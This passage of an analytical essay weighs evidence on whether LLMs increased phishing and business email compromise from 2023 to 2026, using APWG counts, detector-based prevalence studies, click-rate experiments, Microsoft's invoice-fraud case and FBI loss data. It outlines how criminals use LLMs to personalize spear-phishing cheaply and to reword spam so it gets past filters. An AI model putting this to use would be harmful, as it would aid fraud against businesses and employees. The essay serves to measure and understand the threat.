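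The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports from many companies and the public, recorded a 26% fall in phishing sites over the same period, from 1,350,037 in the last quarter of 2022 (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022*, 2022) to 999,956 in the third quarter of 2023 (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023*, 2023). The number of different subject lines in the phishing emails APWG received, which it treats as a rough proxy for the amount of phishing, fell from about 84,000 a month to 31,000.

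These counts show how much the choice of dates matters. The number of sites reached a record 1,624,144 in the first quarter of 2023, which would have seemed to support the claim that ChatGPT was increasing phishing, but it then fell for two quarters while ChatGPT remained available. The counts do not directly refute SlashNext, because one site can serve a huge number of emails and APWG depends on what people choose to report.

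BEC figures can vary even more. Fortra, a security company that supplies data to APWG, recorded a 64% fall in BEC attacks requesting wire transfers in the quarter of ChatGPT's release. In the third quarter of 2023, these attacks rose by 55%, the same percentage Abnormal had reported for all BEC over six months.

ChatGPT could still have helped many fraudsters without much effect on these totals. In June, Shiebler told TechNewsWorld that generative AI "isn't a big deal" for the most capable attackers because they already had such tools. He expected it to "commoditize sophisticated attacks", making them more common. Mika Aalto, head of the security-training company Hoxhunt, told the site that humans still wrote better phishing emails than LLMs did, though the gap was closing. If both were right, generative AI in 2023 mainly helped criminals who wrote badly. Some of them may have sent as many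 emails as before but in better English, which would not change a count of attacks.

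## 2024 to 2026: what later measurements found

### How much malicious email LLMs write

Abnormal never published a test on attacks that people had certainly written. Such a test is easy to set up, because almost nobody used an LLM to write email before ChatGPT. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* to make the first large measurement of AI-written attacks. The researchers came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda Networks, which, like Abnormal, sells email security. They studied hundreds of thousands of malicious or unwanted emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

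The researchers assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT's release, so any of those emails that a detector flagged was a false positive. The share flagged is the detector's false positive rate on real spam and fraud, including the templates and the non-native English. They ran three detectors and also calibrated them on emails they had generated with LLMs, which shows how many AI-written emails each detector misses.

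A detector calibrated like this can estimate the share of AI-written emails even if it cannot settle who wrote any particular one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it flags 1% of emails from before ChatGPT and 15% of emails from a later month, and that it catches 80% of AI-written ones. If b is the share of the later emails that LLMs wrote, then

0.15 = 0.80 × b + 0.01 × (1 − b),

which makes b about 18%. The estimate would be wrong if human fraudsters had started to write more predictably for some other reason, but it is hard to think of one that began in late 2022. A few attackers may already have been using GPT-3, as Shiebler believed. That would make the detector's false positive rate look higher than it is, and so make the estimate too low.

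All three detectors indicated a steady rise in LLM-written emails after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, Hao and colleagues estimated that by April 2025 LLMs were writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the BEC emails.

The figures for 2023 are the most relevant to Abnormal's claims. In *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, Greenberg reports that the AI-written share of BEC emails spiked to just above a tenth in July 2023, the month after Shiebler's post. The article is a weak source for the exact number because it wrongly applies the 51% to all malicious email. If the number is roughly right, Shiebler's claim to see AI-generated attacks almost daily is easy to believe, but people still wrote about nine in ten BEC emails. At that base rate, a detector with the error rates OpenAI published for its 2023 classifier would have been right about only 24% of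 the BEC emails it flagged as AI-written.

Greenberg suggests that AI use is lower in BEC than in spam because targeted attacks still need a human touch. A fraudster who needs a few polite sentences also gains less from a chatbot than a spammer who needs thousands of sales pitches. Part of the gap could come from the detectors, if they miss more AI-written emails when the emails are short. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, seems to have thought the gap was real. According to Channel Insider, he said that people still wrote the vast majority of BEC emails.

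Some companies give much higher figures. KnowBe4, for example, claims that 82% of phishing emails involve LLMs, a figure repeated in *SoK* (2025), an academic review of LLM-written phishing. This claim and Hao and colleagues' lower estimates could both be true, because their main estimates cover spam and BEC rather than credential phishing, and because an attacker can use an LLM without having it write the email. Still, a figure that high needs to be checked against older email, as Hao and colleagues checked theirs.

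Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reports that the emails the researchers classed as AI-written were more formal than the rest, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language, but did not convey more urgency. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reports Hao's conclusion that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails rather than to change their strategy. The findings on grammar and formality are partly circular, because a detector is more likely to flag an email that is formal and free of errors. This objection applies less to the finding on urgency.

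Some of the flagged spam emails were reworded versions of one another. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which a marketer tries two versions of a message and keeps the more successful one. But the emails don't show whether the attackers compared results. They may only have been trying to get past filters that recognize repeated text. Hao told Shein (2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that evading spam filters was one of the two main uses of AI.

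All of this evidence comes only from emails that Barracuda caught among its own customers, mostly in countries where English is widely spoken. If AI-written attacks get past its filters more often than other attacks, their true share is higher than estimated. The estimates also still depend on software that classifies emails by their wording. In Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers*, Cidon acknowledged that the researchers could see only the attack, not how the attacker had produced it.

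### Whether AI-written emails fool more people

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested something close to Abnormal's claim that AI writing attracts more clicks. Their experiment, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, was part of the security training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. They sent each of 7,741 employees one of four kinds of simulated phishing email:

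| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by an LLM | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper reports a 10.0% click rate for the emails personalized by an LLM, but that is a share of emails sent, while its other rates are shares of emails delivered. The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9%.

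The LLM's generic email did no better than the human one. The difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and a 95% confidence interval includes an LLM advantage of at most about one point.

The two emails differed in more than authorship, however. The human one was a fake password reset for the university's file-sharing service, adapted from a template used in earlier training. The LLM's was an invitation to a survey about communication at the university, which the researchers had picked from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human template was presumably well written too, so the comparison is a better test of whether an LLM's text persuades people more than a competent template does. It does not measure the effect of replacing broken English with clean English. The comparison with a competent template is the relevant one for Abnormal's Facebook notice, because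 scammers were already using serviceable English for the same scheme before ChatGPT.

Personalized phishing, often called spear phishing, did much better. The researchers' software searched the web for each address, then had LLMs summarize what it found about the person and write an email from a plausible sender, such as a conference organizer.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost tripled the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because only people with information about them online could receive a personalized email, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have such information, and these people clicked more often than the other recipients of generic emails. Averaged over the paper's three subgroups, their click rates were about 6.8% for the LLM's email and 4.9% for the human one.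 The 10.4% rate for personalized emails is roughly one and a half to two times as high. The difference between 6.8% and 4.9% is only about six clicks, so it is not good evidence that the LLM's generic email worked better on this group.

More information about recipients did not lead to more clicks. The third of recipients with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalized emails, compared with more than 12% in the other two thirds. The LLMs reused slightly less of the long profiles, which may explain some of the difference, but recipients with long profiles may also be warier.

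A human expert was much better than the LLMs at personalizing emails. For each of 100 people, a senior security researcher spent five minutes reading about them and two minutes writing an email, and 24 of them clicked. With so few recipients, the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the LLMs' rate. The researchers chose open-source models that an attacker could run on their own computers and made little effort to find the best ones, so stronger models would probably narrow the gap.

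The LLMs were far cheaper, though. Sending all 3,310 personalized emails would cost an attacker about $150, or 45 cents a click, by the paper's estimate. The human expert needed about 29 minutes of work for each click. Criminals can now send individually written emails to thousands of people, which used to be impractical, and this seems a more serious change than better grammar.

The rates would be different in a real attack. The university had warned everyone about phishing a week before the first emails went out, which probably reduced clicks, and had set its spam filter to let the emails through. More importantly for Abnormal's examples, click rates don't measure how many payroll departments would have changed the employee's bank details.

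Smaller experiments have produced less consistent results. Czybik and colleagues summarize one from 2023, in which Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 112 people. Between 19% and 28% clicked on ordinary phishing emails, 30% to 44% on emails by GPT-4, and 69% to 79% on emails that people had written using techniques of psychological manipulation. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 28 people, so a difference of ten percentage points is about three people.

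*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) describes an experiment with 101 participants in which personalized emails had a click rate of 54% whether they were written entirely by AI or by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. The Braunschweig experiment had a far larger sample but used weaker models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict about what the best LLMs can do.

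Neither result separates the effect of good English from that of good personalization. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) addresses this question. The researchers had LLMs write phishing emails based on people's social media posts, and had other LLMs rate them alongside real phishing emails collected by APWG. One of the largest gaps was in personalization, where the generated emails scored between 75% and 92%, depending on the model, and the real ones scored 8.6%. The paper attributes the advantage mainly to the social media information rather than to fluency alone. But the scores are LLMs' ratings, and the study did not test whether people would fall for the generated emails.

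### Evidence other than the wording

In September 2026, Microsoft described a large invoice fraud with a different kind of evidence for AI involvement. Between 3 and 5 August, someone sent more than a million emails to businesses, mostly in the United States. The sender posed as the chief executive or another leader of the recipient's company and told the accounts department to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000. A fake invoice from ServiceNow, a business software company, appeared below the message, followed by an invented conversation between the two companies' executives about the purchase.

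The Crimson Kingsnake group had used the same basic trick in 2022, backing up false invoices with a fake executive. The 2026 attacker put the whole story into one email and sent it to a huge number of people.

Microsoft's evidence came mostly from the emails' HTML, the code that controls how a message looks. The code contained neatly labeled headings and long comments explaining what each section was for. Recipients do not see these comments, and a fraudster has little reason to write them, but LLMs often add them to code they generate. Unlike a word-rank test, this evidence does not depend on how predictable the English is.

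The comments are not conclusive either. Human programmers also comment their code, and the attacker could have copied a well-documented template from elsewhere. The comments are also better evidence of who wrote the code than of who wrote the message, since someone could paste their own text into an AI-generated layout. Microsoft counted long dashes as another sign of AI, but this is much weaker evidence because plenty of people use them. The company cautioned that the signs "do not independently establish the extent to which AI generated campaign content".

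The emails also contained mistakes that a recipient could have noticed. One subject line had "Parment" for "Payment", which could be a person's typing error or an attempt to get past a filter. The supposedly forwarded messages lacked the usual details of a forwarded email. The story also contradicted itself, which fluent English does not fix. In the invented conversation, the chief executive asked ServiceNow to send the invoice straight to the accounts department without copying him in, yet the invoice then arrived from the chief executive.

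The most direct evidence of authorship comes from AI companies, which don't need a detector because they can see what a customer asked for and what the model wrote in reply. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from Cambodia, that were producing recruitment messages in several languages for a job scam. The scammers offered high pay for trivial online tasks and later asked their victims for money.

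But these records cannot show how common the practice is. A company sees only the use of its own models and reports only the accounts it has caught. Someone who runs an open-source model on their own computer, as Czybik and colleagues did, leaves no record with any AI company. It may also be hard to connect text from a banned account with a particular email a victim received.

### What victims lost

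BEC losses reported to the FBI's IC3 rose about 11% from 2022 to 2025, roughly the same as inflation. They were about $2.7 billion in 2022 (almost all of it before ChatGPT), $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. SecureWorld's *FBI*, a summary of the latest annual report, gives $3.046 billion for 2025. If LLMs had made BEC much more effective, one might expect losses to have risen more sharply.

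The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to count complaints linked to AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million across all types of crime. BEC accounted for $30.3 million of this, or about 1% of all BEC losses. This figure includes cloned voices as well as AI-generated emails, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

IC3 applied the AI label only when the person filing the complaint mentioned AI, according to PPC Land's *ai linked fraud costs americans 893 million fbi reports for 2025*, so the 1% is not an estimate of how much BEC involves AI. Someone who has paid a false invoice usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the email. Victims are more likely to suspect AI if they heard a strange voice on the phone or saw an odd video. A victim could also wrongly blame AI for an email that a person wrote.

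Victims linked AI to $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud. The FBI wrote that this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because the gap would also exist if most of these frauds did not use AI.

The yearly totals also include only what victims report, and a few very large thefts can change them. They combine the number of attacks, the share that succeed and the amount stolen each time. Companies have been buying better filters and training their staff throughout this period, so the totals could look much the same whether LLMs made no difference or made fraudulent emails more effective while these defences stopped more of them.
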